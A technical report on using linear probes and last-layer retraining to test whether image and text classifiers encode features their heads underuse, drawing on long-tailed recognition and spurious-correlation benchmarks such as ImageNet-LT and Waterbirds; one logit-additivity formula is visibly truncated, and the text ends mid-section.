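# Linear-probe evidence that networks encode features they do not use

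## Representation, head and linear probe

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to the internal activations of a trained neural network to find out what information those activations carry. Probes are standard in interpretability research, and they also figure in a narrower debate about why networks fail. Image and text classifiers trained in the ordinary way often do well on average but badly on rare classes, or on small groups of examples that break a pattern common in the training data. Replacing only the last layer of such a network with a newly fitted one often recovers much of the lost accuracy. Many researchers conclude that the network had learned the features it needed and that its original last layer combined them badly. Whether a probe's success supports that conclusion depends on what a probe measures.

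### The parts of a classifier

A network that sorts inputs into classes divides into two pieces. The long piece, with nearly all the layers, turns an input x (a photograph, say, or a sentence) into a list of numbers h(x), the representation. In ResNet-50, an image network on which much of this literature relies, the list has 2,048 entries. The short piece, the head, is a single linear layer with a matrix of weights W and a vector of offsets b. It computes one score per class:

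scores = W h(x) + b

Each class's score is a weighted sum of the entries of h(x), and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Softmax converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total, which leaves the order of the classes unchanged. A wrong answer can arise either because h(x) lacks information the task requires or because the weights combine its entries badly. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) bases its whole analysis on this distinction.

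Ordinary training fits both pieces together by empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the parameters θ that minimize the average loss over the n training examples,

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the correct label of example xᵢ and the loss ℓ is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that label. Every example counts once, so a class counts in proportion to its size. In a long-tailed dataset this matters a great deal. ImageNet-LT, one of the datasets that Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, used, has 1,000 classes, the largest with 1,280 training images and the smallest with 5. A network could fail on the whole of that smallest class at about the price of five mistakes in the largest. Researchers had long tried to help such tail classes by resampling the data or reweighting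 the loss, and Kang and colleagues pointed out that nobody could tell from the results whether these remedies produced a better representation or merely shifted the boundaries that the head draws between classes.

Imbalance can also occur within classes. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of places. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The bird is the core feature because it defines the label. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. Each combination of label and background is a group, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. In CelebA, a dataset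 of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognize blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature. Blond men make up 1,387 of its 162,770 examples.

Balancing the classes does not remove this kind of imbalance. In MultiNLI, each pair of sentences is labelled by whether one sentence contradicts the other, follows from it (entailment) or does neither. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) notes that these three classes are balanced from the start. But negation words are so strongly associated with contradiction that only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples combine a negation with the label "entailment".

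An average hides failures on groups of this size. The usual measure is therefore worst-group accuracy, the lowest test accuracy over all groups. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues found that a network trained by ERM reached 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group. The same network classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly in every group, the smallest included, so it had fitted the rare cases and still failed on new ones of the same kind. (They also studied Group DRO, a training objective that replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst-off group.)

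### Fitting a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its name. They took the activations at some layer of a trained network, fitted a linear classifier to predict the label from them, and made sure that nothing in this fit could alter the network. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the same body. In this report's setting the probe sits at the last layer before the head. It has its own weights V and offsets a, and it gives the label y the probability

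p(y | x) = the entry for y in softmax(V h(x) + a).

To fit it, one freezes h and minimizes

−(1/m) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + λ‖V‖

over V and a, using m labelled examples. This is regularized logistic regression. The penalty λ‖V‖ grows with the size of the weights and so discourages the fit from relying on many entries of h(x) at once. The problem is convex, which means that it has no false minima in which the search could get stuck. Alain and Bengio valued this because the result then reflects the features and the data, and the luck of the optimizer drops out. They also warned that a probe with very many features can fit anything, random labels included, and for that reason only its accuracy on new examples counts.

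If a probe predicts a property well on new examples, the property can be decoded from that representation at that accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, adds that a probe's failure is harder to interpret, because the information may be absent or the probe may be too weak to extract it. A linear probe has a further advantage at the last layer, where V h(x) + a has exactly the same form as the head, so the head could have had any weights the probe learns.

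### The group-balanced version

What the probe learns depends heavily on its training examples. If 95% of the waterbirds in them appear over water, weighting the background lowers the probe's training loss, as it did for the original head. To remove this benefit of using the background, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. DFR trains a network by ERM on all the training data, discards the head, and computes h(x) for a much smaller labelled set. In the main version this set comes from held-out data, which Kirichenko and colleagues found worked better than examples the network had trained on.

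The set must contain equal numbers from every group, so they keep every held-out example of the smallest group and draw a random subset of the same size from each of the others. Half of the waterbirds then appear over land, and the background no longer predicts the type of bird. Next they rescale each entry of h(x) to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and fit a logistic regression that penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which is useful on Waterbirds because about 500 examples have to determine 2,048 weights. They choose the penalty strength λ by fitting on one half of the held-out set and checking worst-group accuracy on the other half, then refit on the whole set.

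Drawing equal numbers from each group leaves out most of the examples in the larger groups, so they fit the regression ten times, each time on a new random balanced subset, and average the ten sets of weights. Because the classifiers are linear, the averaged weights give the average of the ten scores.

Kirichenko and colleagues intended DFR as a repair, for which only the resulting accuracy matters. Izmailov and colleagues used it to measure representations. They took worst-group accuracy after DFR as the quality of a representation, and they measured the spurious feature by fitting a second classifier to predict the background instead of the bird. Interpreting DFR results this way requires more care. Hill and colleagues treat DFR as the group-balanced case of a family of methods that retrain the last layer. They write that success in all of these methods presupposes that ERM learned both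 the core and the spurious features and weighted the spurious ones too heavily in the last layer. This assumption concerns the original head as well as the representation.

### Ignored or outweighed

An example with two features shows why we need separate evidence about the old head. Let h(x) = (c, s), where each entry is +1 or −1. The core feature c always equals the label, and the spurious feature s equals it in 95% of cases. The proportion is about the same in Waterbirds, where the spurious feature doesn't match the label in 240 of the 4,795 training images, according to the group sizes that Kirichenko and colleagues list. In the two majority groups s = c, and in the two minority groups s = −c. A head with weights (w₁, w₂) and no offset predicts the sign of w₁c + w₂s.

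A head with weights (1, 2) gives a score of 3c in the majority groups, which has the right sign, and c − 2c = −c in the minority groups, which always has the wrong sign. This head is correct on 95% of examples on average and 0% in the minority groups, although its input explicitly contains the label. A probe with weights (1, 0) is correct on 100% of examples in every group.

DFR would find those probe weights, up to a scale factor. In a balanced set, both values of s are equally common for each label, so the weights (v₁, v₂) and (v₁, −v₂) give the same loss. Because the loss is convex, it is no higher at their midpoint, (v₁, 0).

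With features this clean, ERM would not end up at (1, 2) if it ran long enough, because c alone separates the data perfectly. In a photograph, though, the bird may be fainter or noisier in h(x) than the background, and a large network can fit the few minority images in its training set by whatever else happens to distinguish them. The gap on CelebA between 99.9% in training and 41.1% at test is at least compatible with this explanation.

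Now take a head with weights (0, 1). Its score is s, which is right in the majority groups and wrong in the minority groups, so it too scores 95% on average and 0% on the minority. In fact the two heads make the same prediction on every possible input, and no test set composed of these four groups can tell them apart, however one mixes the groups. The probe cannot do so either, since DFR throws the head away before the fit begins and returns (1, 0) in both cases. What does tell them apart is setting s to 0:

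| Weights | Score if s = c | Score if s = −c | Score if s = 0 | Accuracy if s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head (1, 2) | 3c | −c | c | 100% |
| Head (0, 1) | c | −c | 0 | 50%, by guessing |
| Probe (1, 0) | c | c | c | 100% |

The phrase "encoded but unused" covers two different conditions. In the head (0, 1), the core feature has weight zero and is ignored, so changing it has no effect. In the head (1, 2), the core feature contributes to every score with the correct sign, but the spurious feature outweighs it whenever the two point in opposite directions.

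Strictly speaking, a classifier still uses a feature that another feature outweighs. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) defines a classifier as using a variable if intervening to set that variable to different values changes the distribution of the classifier's output. Whether a feature counts as used can therefore depend on which output is measured. Suppose s stays at +1 and c switches from +1 to −1. With the head (1, 2), the score falls from 3 to 1 and the predicted class stays the same, but the probability of that class drops from about 95% to 73% (taking the score as log-odds). An experimenter who recorded only predicted classes would see no effect of c and might wrongly conclude that the head ignores it. With the head (0, 1), which does ignore c, the probability stays at 73%.

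Setting s to 0 in an image requires removing whatever carries s, and what remains may still push the score one way. Kirichenko and colleagues had this problem with composite images whose top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1 as the spurious feature. Blacking out the top half isn't neutral, because a 1 usually has fewer white pixels than a 0, so an empty half may resemble a 1. On Waterbirds, they found that the score of a whole image is close to the sum of the scores of the bird alone and the background alone, which fits the reading that a feature is outweighed better than the reading that it is ignored.

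### What a successful probe leaves open

A linear probe tests whether a feature is in the representation, but only to the extent that a linear classifier can extract it. Suppose that the representation were h(x) = (s, cs). Multiplying the two entries gives back c exactly, yet every linear classifier predicting c has a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Su and Zhang accordingly distinguish encoding, which they define through the mutual information between a representation and a variable, from decodability, which is relative to a particular family of classifiers. For the last layer, considering only linear classifiers is reasonable because the head is also linear and could not have recovered c from such a representation either.

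A feature that a probe can decode may not come from training on the target task. When Alain and Bengio probed a small, untrained convolutional network for handwritten digits, the test error fell from 8% to 2% across its random layers. In the literature on spurious features, the networks are mostly pretrained. Hill and colleagues, following common practice, start from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, for Waterbirds and CelebA, and from a language model trained on books and Wikipedia for the text datasets. If a probe then decodes the bird, the feature may come from the ImageNet training. Izmailov and colleagues checked for this by running the same probe on the network before and after training on the target dataset, and comparing the results to see what that training added or removed.

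A probe alone cannot show whether the head uses the feature. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish the information that can be decoded from a representation from the information that later computation uses, and Barez and colleagues list "the model uses it" among the claims that probing alone cannot support. Su and Zhang's proof is similar to the example above: a representation holds two independent variables, the classifier takes the sign of one, and a readout recovers the other perfectly. Inspecting the weights is enough when the head has only two, but a real head has thousands, and a feature such as "waterbird" may be spread over many entries of the representation that also vary with the background. Tests of use therefore have to alter or remove the feature and record what happens to the network's own output.

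## Rare image classes recovered by refitting the head

Kang and colleagues tested whether the usual remedies for class imbalance affect the representation or only the head. They trained the representation, froze it, and then fitted a new head to it. The new head recovered much of the lost accuracy on rare classes. They concluded that "data imbalance might not be an issue in learning high-quality representations", and their experiment made this view prominent in work on long-tailed data.

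### Two stages and four ways of sampling

Kang and colleagues use three datasets with uneven class sizes. Researchers made two of them, ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, by removing images from balanced collections until the class sizes fell off steeply. Places-LT has 365 classes, the largest with 4,980 training images and the smallest with 5. The third dataset, iNaturalist 2018, covers 8,142 species and was uneven from the start. The test sets are balanced, so overall accuracy is the plain average over classes. Kang and colleagues also report accuracy separately for many-shot classes (more than 100 training images), medium-shot classes (20 to 100) and few-shot classes (fewer than 20).

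In the first stage they trained the whole network, head included, and varied how often it saw each class. If class j has n_j training images, the probability that the next image comes from class j is

p_j = n_j^q / Σᵢ nᵢ^q.

With q = 1, every image is equally likely to be drawn, which is ordinary ERM, or instance-balanced sampling. With q = 0, every class is equally likely (class-balanced sampling), and q = 1/2 is a compromise called square-root sampling. The largest class of ImageNet-LT has 256 times as many images as the smallest, so it is drawn 256 times as often under q = 1, 16 times as often under q = 1/2 and equally often under q = 0. The remaining scheme, progressively balanced sampling, shifts steadily from instance-balanced to class-balanced probabilities during training.

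None of these schemes adds images to the dataset. *LIFT+* (Shi, Wei and Li, 2025) reports that ImageNet-LT has 115,800 images. If an epoch is that many draws, class-balanced sampling shows the network each of the five images in the smallest class about 23 times per epoch, or about 2,000 times over the 90 epochs of training. Under ERM, the network sees each of them 90 times.

In the second stage, Kang and colleagues froze the representation and replaced the head. Their most direct replacement was a linear probe, which they trained from random weights for 10 epochs with class-balanced sampling. They trained it on the same images they had used to train the representation, whereas the main version of DFR uses held-out images.

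### Results on ImageNet-LT

The main analysis uses ResNeXt-50, an image network about the same size as ResNet-50. The table gives percent accuracy on the balanced test data.

| Training | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, instance-balanced (ERM) | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Joint, class-balanced | 61.8 | 40.1 | 15.5 | 45.1 |
| Joint, square-root | 64.3 | 41.2 | 17.0 | 46.8 |
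| Joint, progressively balanced | 61.9 | 43.2 | 19.4 | 47.2 |
| ERM representation, refitted head | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |
| ERM representation, rescaled head (one setting) | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.7 | 49.4 |
| ERM representation, rescaled head (learned factors) | 60.2 | 47.2 | 30.3 | 49.9 |

Refitting the head more than triples few-shot accuracy and lowers many-shot accuracy by 4.4 points. Changing the sampling during joint training also helps, but the best of those networks reaches only 19.4% on few-shot classes. Kang and colleagues then fitted balanced heads to the representations from the other three sampling schemes. The ERM representation was best overall and on medium- and few-shot classes, and they base their claim about imbalance directly on this comparison.

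They also tested whether training the representation along with the head would improve it. Fine-tuning the whole network a second time at the standard learning rate gave 46.3% overall accuracy, compared with 49.5% for retraining only the head. At a tenth of that learning rate, fine-tuning the whole network gave 48.8%. Few-shot accuracy was lower in both runs (24.5% and 22.8%) than with a frozen representation (27.0%). Further training of the representation therefore did not help, but the often-cited 46.3% overstates the harm.

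### Weight norms and class size

A simple regularity in the ERM head accounts for much of its failure. Leaving out the offset, which Kang and colleagues found to be negligible, the score of class j is

w_j · h(x) = ‖w_j‖ ‖h(x)‖ cos θ_j,

where w_j is the class's weight vector, ‖w_j‖ its length (its norm) and θ_j the angle between w_j and the representation. After joint training with ERM, the norms rise with the number of training images in the class. The gradient of the loss suggests why. An image of class j adds a multiple of its own representation to w_j, and an image of any other class subtracts one, so a frequent class receives far more of the additions that lengthen its vector. When Kang and colleagues refitted the head with class-balanced sampling, the norms came out nearly equal, with those of few-shot classes slightly larger.

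They then tried to correct the norms without refitting anything. In the procedure they call τ-normalization, each weight vector becomes

w_j / ‖w_j‖^τ,

so that τ = 0 changes nothing and τ = 1 makes all the norms equal. Suppose that an image of a rare class has a cosine of 0.6 with that class's vector and 0.4 with the vector of a frequent class, and that the norms are 1 and 2. With ‖h(x)‖ = 1, the scores are 0.6 and 0.8, and the network picks the frequent class. At τ = 0.7 the longer vector shrinks to 2^0.3, or about 1.23, its score falls to 0.49, and the rare class wins.

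On ImageNet-LT, τ = 0.7 gave 49.4% accuracy overall, about the same as a full refit, and did better on few-shot classes. Kang and colleagues chose this value on validation data and got the same value using only the training images. A variant that learns one scaling factor per class reached 49.9%.

Multiplying w_j by a positive number doesn't change the order of images by their score for class j, so the gain cannot come from a new way of reading the representation. For many rare classes, the ERM head already had a direction that picked out their images, but the longer vectors for frequent classes produced higher scores. In the terms of the previous section's two-feature example, the original head outweighed this information rather than ignoring it.

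Rescaling the head by τ-normalization is better evidence about the original network than refitting it, because rescaling sets a single number, while a refit sets about two million weights that may extract something the old ones never did. The success of τ-normalization does not show that the old head was badly trained for its own task, since frequent classes really are more common in the training data and a head that leans towards them makes fewer errors there. The balanced test removes that advantage, so part of the gain from refitting comes from correcting this mismatch between training and test frequencies.

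### What remains in the head after a better loss

The loss function can also correct for the mismatch during training. Balanced Softmax, now a standard baseline, adds log π_c to the score of each class c, where π_c is the class's share of the training images, and drops the term at test time. On ImageNet-LT, this lowers the smallest class's score by log 256, about 5.5, relative to the largest class's, so the network has to learn a correspondingly higher score for the smallest class.

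Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, tested whether refitting the head still helps after such training. They trained each network with Balanced Softmax, froze everything except the head, and continued training the head from its existing weights on batches with equal numbers of images per class. Their heads score each class by the cosine between its weight vector and the image's representation, so weight norms cannot affect the score, and any gain from the second stage must come from changes in the weight vectors' directions.

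Few-shot accuracy rose in all three training runs for each of the eight combinations of dataset and imbalance tested. The average gain was 5.2 points on CIFAR-100-LT (small images in 100 classes) when the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. It was 6.9 points on ImageNet-LT and 9.8 on Places-LT. Overall accuracy changed much less. It rose 0.3 points on that version of CIFAR-100-LT and 0.7 on Places-LT, but fell from 51.0% to 49.4% on ImageNet-LT, where many-shot accuracy dropped from 63.6% to 54.5%.

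Terven and colleagues infer that part of the remaining tail error lies in the head. This is probably right, but their design inflates the estimate of how much. In the second stage they both balance the batches and keep log π_c in the loss, though either correction alone would suit a balanced test. With both, an unconstrained head that fits the loss perfectly has raw scores that favour rare classes by the factor 1/π_c, so some of the few-shot gain comes from shifting predictions towards rare classes. Such a shift would also produce the large drop in many-shot accuracy on ImageNet-LT. They list as a limitation that they did not test other second-stage losses.

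Their few-shot percentages are also not comparable with those of Kang and colleagues. On ImageNet-LT, their overall accuracy is almost exactly the plain average of the three bucket accuracies, which implies buckets of about equal size. For Kang and colleagues' ERM network, that average is 37.0% but the reported overall accuracy is 44.4%, so Kang and colleagues' few-shot bucket must hold a much smaller share of the classes.

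### Does imbalance leave the features unharmed?

The evidence so far concerns the head, but Kang and colleagues also make a claim about the representation, which their own tables give reasons to doubt. On ImageNet-LT, few-shot classes still trail many-shot classes by 34.5 points in accuracy after the refit. Rescaling narrows the gap to 28.4 points, partly by lowering many-shot accuracy.

A poorer representation of rare classes would produce such a gap, but so would a shortage of data for the new head. With 5 to 19 images of a class, a linear layer can only roughly estimate where that class lies, however good the representation is. The experiment cannot separate these causes because it trains both the representation and the head on the same few images. Kang and colleagues also tried more flexible heads, with two and three layers. These scored lower than the linear head (48.0% and 47.7% overall,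 against 49.4%), and few-shot accuracy fell as well. They took this as a sign that the representation was already good enough for a linear head, but the evidence is weak because a larger head also overfits more easily on so few images.

The comparison of sampling schemes has a different weakness. It only ranks four representations learned from the same long-tailed images, and even the best of them may be poor. Class-balanced sampling repeats the five images of the smallest class thousands of times without adding variety, so its failure to improve the representation shows only that repetition doesn't help. Testing whether imbalance harms the representation requires a comparison with a network trained on balanced data of the same total size.

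On Places-LT, τ-normalization lowers ERM's many-shot accuracy from 45.7% to 37.8% and raises its few-shot accuracy from 8.2% to 31.8%, leaving a gap of only 6 points. These results are weaker support than they first appear because Kang and colleagues started from a ResNet-152 pretrained on the full, balanced ImageNet. Features that serve the rare scenes may have been there before the network saw any long-tailed data.

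The iNaturalist results are harder to dismiss than those on Places-LT because Shi and colleagues list the networks among those trained from scratch, so pretraining cannot explain them. With ResNet-50 and 200 epochs, ERM reached 75.7% accuracy on many-shot species and 61.7% on few-shot species. τ-normalization changed these to 71.1% and 69.3%, shrinking the gap from 14.0 points to 1.8. Training on common species may help the network represent similar rare ones, such as a rare warbler that looks like common warblers. The ERM head also did far better on rare classes here than on ImageNet-LT. The results show that long-tailed training can yield a representation that serves rare classes nearly as well as frequent ones, but not that it usually does.

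*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) made the missing comparison. It trains one ResNet-50 on ImageNet-LT and another on a balanced subset of ImageNet with the same total number of images, then fits linear classifiers to both frozen networks on the balanced subset. Each new head therefore has equal and reasonably plentiful data for every class, which removes the data shortage that makes Kang and colleagues' result hard to interpret. With ordinary supervised training, the network trained on long-tailed data did worse on low-shot classes and better on many-shot ones than the one trained on the balanced subset. Its overall accuracy was also lower, by more than the 0.71 points lost by MoCo-v2, a self-supervised method, which learns from images without their labels. *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance* (2021) also reports a much larger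 gap between balanced and imbalanced training for supervised networks. It proposes that training without labels picks up features of frequent classes that are irrelevant to their labels but useful for recognizing other things.

On this evidence, imbalance does harm supervised features. This is consistent with all of Kang and colleagues' measurements, because none of their four representations was trained on balanced data.

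### Probes of contrastively trained networks

More recent work applies probes to networks trained without a classification head. Supervised contrastive learning trains the representation by pulling together images with the same label and pushing apart images with different labels. Researchers fit a classifier only afterwards, so a head trained alongside the features cannot be the cause of failures on rare classes.

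Lin and Yuan (2025), in *Long-Tailed Recognition via Information-Preservable Two-Stage Learning*, measured linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT, a long-tailed version of a ten-class set of small images, for three methods designed for long-tailed data. The gap between accuracy on many-shot classes and on few-shot classes, which here have up to 200 images, was 52.7 points for k-positive contrastive learning and 45.1 and 43.5 points for the other two methods. Kang et al. (2021) introduced k-positive contrastive learning in *Exploring Balanced Feature Spaces for Representation Learning* to make features both discriminative and balanced.

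How much of such a gap comes from the features depends on the data used to fit the probe, because a probe fitted to long-tailed data would lean towards frequent classes even on excellent features. But that cannot explain the differences between methods. Lin and Yuan's own method, which gives each image several partners from its class and contrasts them with images from other classes, scored 69.4% on many-shot and 67.6% on few-shot classes in the same evaluation. Changing the temperature of its loss, which controls how sharply similarity counts, moved the few-shot result from 73.0% to 56.8% and the many-shot result from 65.1% to 73.1%. The method's many-shot and few-shot scores were nearly equal on CIFAR-10-LT, but on the harder CIFAR-100-LT they were 57.2% and 26.6%.

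There is a theoretical account of why contrastive features come out skewed. Jeong, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking Representation Geometry in Supervised Contrastive Learning under Long-Tailed Data*, start from the ideal arrangement, in which all images of a class share one point on a sphere and the points for different classes are equally far apart. For three classes these are three directions at 120 degrees to one another. They prove that this arrangement does not minimize two widely used contrastive losses when class sizes are very unequal. One of the two had been designed to balance the classes, but it does so only within the term for each image. Adding up the terms gives

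total loss = Σ_y (B_y / B) × (average loss of class y),

where B_y is the number of images of class y in a batch of B, so frequent classes count for more again. Replacing B_y / B by one over the number of classes restores the ideal arrangement as the minimum. *Targeted Supervised Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Recognition*, the 2021 paper behind one of the three methods that Lin and Yuan probed, had already observed the pattern in experiments: that paper reports that the feature space becomes less uniform as the imbalance grows.

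The ERM loss also weights classes by size, so a similar skew is plausible in ordinary classifiers. However, the proofs cover only contrastive losses, and Kang and colleagues trained with cross-entropy. Classes in a skewed arrangement can also remain linearly separable, so the skew alone does not determine what a probe could recover.

### When fine-tuning damages rare classes

Shi and colleagues studied how to adapt a large pretrained network to long-tailed data, which is closer to current practice. Their main network is CLIP, which learned to match images with captions and can classify without further training by comparing an image with short phrases such as "a photo of a cat". They compared this baseline with training only a new head, fine-tuning every weight, and their own method, LIFT+, which adds a small set of new weights and freezes the original ones. All the trained versions start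 from a head built from the class names and use a loss that corrects for class frequency in the same way as Balanced Softmax. The entries are accuracies in percent.

| Adaptation of CLIP | ImageNet-LT, many-shot | ImageNet-LT, few-shot | Places-LT, many-shot | Places-LT, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0 | 67.2 | 37.5 | 45.9 |
| New head only | 77.9 | 67.7 | 49.3 | 47.8 |
| All weights | 81.3 | 51.9 | 51.9 | 35.0 |
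| LIFT+ | 81.0 | 73.4 | 51.5 | 51.7 |

Fine-tuning every weight improves accuracy on frequent classes but lowers it on rare ones, by 15.3 points on ImageNet-LT and 10.9 on Places-LT. Shi and colleagues measured how close each image's features lie to the average for its class, separately for training and test images. After full fine-tuning, the two distributions no longer matched for rare classes. A head trained on the training images is therefore fitted to the wrong distribution for new images of a rare class, and it underestimates how likely they are to belong to that class.

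They did not fit a fresh probe with plentiful data to the fine-tuned network, so the 15-point loss is in the network's own predictions, and nobody has shown how much of it a new head could recover. The distance measurements do suggest that the representation itself got worse, and so does a further experiment in which they kept the original architecture and trained only a small, arbitrarily chosen share of its weights. Few-shot accuracy on ImageNet-LT then rose to 72.5%, while many-shot accuracy was 80.9%, almost as high as after full fine-tuning. Training on long-tailed images can evidently improve the features of rare classes. The damage appears when a very large number of weights can adjust to a handful of images per class.

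## Decoding the bird when the model goes by the background

Long-tailed classes are a fairly mild test of the idea that networks learn more than their heads use, since much of what a refitted head corrects there is class frequency. Waterbirds is a harder test. A network that classifies a gull in a forest as a landbird has relied on the background, and it may never have learned what a gull looks like. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues removed the background from the test images without changing the network, and separately refitted the head while keeping the images intact.

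### The four groups

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds images by cutting out birds with pixel masks and placing them on backgrounds of ocean, lake, bamboo forest or broadleaf forest. Seabirds such as gulls and puffins and waterfowl such as mallards and grebes count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear over the matching background. The validation and test sets split each kind evenly between water and land backgrounds so that the unusual combinations have enough images to measure accuracy reliably.

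| Group | Training images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 |

In their text, Kirichenko and colleagues assign the four training sizes to the wrong groups, giving 3,498 images to waterbirds on water and 56 to landbirds on water. According to Sagawa and colleagues, the group of 56 is waterbirds on land. Those 56 are 5% of all waterbirds, so the other 95%, about 1,064 images, should show waterbirds on water, and 1,057 is the only size close to that. A figure in the first version of Kirichenko and colleagues' paper has the labels in the same order as the table above.

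The correction matters for interpreting the results because a waterbird on land has two disadvantages. Land backgrounds usually appear with landbirds, and landbirds make up about 77% of the training images.

### Taking the background away

For the first test, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, starting from ImageNet weights, on several versions of the data. In the standard version, bird and background agree 95% of the time. The second version leaves out the 240 images where the two disagree, so the correlation is 100%. For the third, the researchers swapped backgrounds until the correlation was 50%, so the background carries no information about the bird. The fourth contains only birds on plain grey. They then tested each network on ordinary test images and on the same birds over grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

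| Training images | Test images with backgrounds | Test images on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% correlation | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% correlation | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% correlation | 38.4 | 94.6 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

(The 94.6% comes from the first version of the paper. The final version gives 94%.)

On grey images only the type of bird distinguishes the groups, so the worst group is the class on which the network is less accurate. The original head made all the predictions, without refitting. If that head ignored the bird, all grey images would give it nearly the same input, so it would put them all in one class and score 0% on the other. Accuracy above 93% on both classes rules this out, even for the network trained without any birds over the wrong background. In terms of the earlier example with two features, the head uses the bird, but the background outweighs it.

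Removing the 240 mismatched images, only 5% of the training set, lowers the network's worst-group accuracy by 35 points but doesn't change its accuracy on grey images. The mismatched images seem to change how much the network relies on the background relative to the bird, while its ability to recognize the bird stays the same.

The network trained only on grey images also did poorly on its worst group once real backgrounds appeared (75.2%), no better than the network trained at 95% correlation, although the background had never predicted anything in its training. A low worst-group score on ordinary images can therefore come from unfamiliarity with cluttered scenes as well as from a learned shortcut. Only the contrast between the two columns, together with the 91.9% in the first row, is evidence of the shortcut. Pretrained ImageNet features also support a good bird probe before any training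 on Waterbirds, so the test does not show where the bird features came from.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks to classify the background, with the bird as the spurious feature, and got results similar to those for bird classification. At 95% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on whole images and 93.1% on backgrounds without birds. At 100% it was 36.1% and 92.7%. They conclude that networks have no particular bias towards backgrounds on this dataset. That seems right for the correlated versions, but the results were less symmetric for networks trained without the spurious feature. A network trained on empty backgrounds still reached 91.8% when birds were added, whereas one trained on birds against grey fell to 75.2% when backgrounds were added. This may be because the background fills most of the picture.

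### Scores that add

The grey test has a loophole. The head might respond to the bird only when nothing else is in the picture, and the background, when present, might suppress the bird features before they ever reach the head. To see how the two interact, Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained on Waterbirds and compared its scores for three versions of each test image: the whole image, the bird on grey, and the background without the bird. This is the comparison behind the sum mentioned earlier:

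score(bird on background) ≈ score(bird alone) + score,

They call this logit additivity, a logit being a class score before softmax.

Suppose a mallard alone scores +1.5 for "waterbird" and a forest alone scores −2.5. A mallard in a forest then scores about −1.0, and the network calls it a landbird. On a grey background, the mallard scores +1.5 and the network classifies it correctly. If the scores add in this way, the network uses the bird on every image, including those it misclassifies, because swapping the bird would change the score by the same amount on any background.

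A linear head makes such a relation possible but does not guarantee it. If the representation of the whole image were the sum of the representations of its two parts, the scores would add exactly, apart from the head's constant offset, which the sum counts twice. But the layers below the head are not linear and could mix bird and background in any way, so additivity had to be checked empirically. Kirichenko and colleagues' scatter plots show a good match with some spread. The scores of whole images also correlated more closely with the bird's scores than with the background's. These results are for the network trained on the ordinary dataset. The one trained at 100% correlation, where additivity would matter most, might behave differently.

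### Refitting the head

The grey test suggests that reweighting the same features would repair the network, and DFR, the refit on group-balanced held-out images, confirms this. Averaged over five runs, DFR raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9% and lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network without any mismatched images and refitted its head on a balanced subset of the training set, using 56 images from each group, or 224 per fit. This raised its worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9%.

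Worst-group accuracy also varies much less after refitting. Across eight settings of the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and image augmentation, it ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% in the original networks and from 88.0% to 93.1% in the same networks after DFR. A network's original worst-group accuracy is thus a poor guide to what its representation contains, at least on this dataset and with pretrained weights.

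The method helps less with an ordinary ImageNet network that relies on texture. On images whose shape indicates one class and whose texture indicates another, a standard ResNet-50 follows the shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted its head on a stylized copy of ImageNet, in which image processing had replaced the natural textures, and the figure rose to 34.0%. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the stylized images reached 81.4%. Refitting could give the head any weights, so most of the gap between 34.0% and 81.4% must come from the layers beneath it.

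### An easy digit above a harder picture

In Waterbirds, bird and background are about equally easy for a pretrained network. A network may be less likely to learn core features when the spurious feature is much simpler. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) designed images to test this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. In their version, the top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1 from the MNIST dataset and the bottom half shows a car or a truck from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Zeros always appear with cars and ones with trucks.

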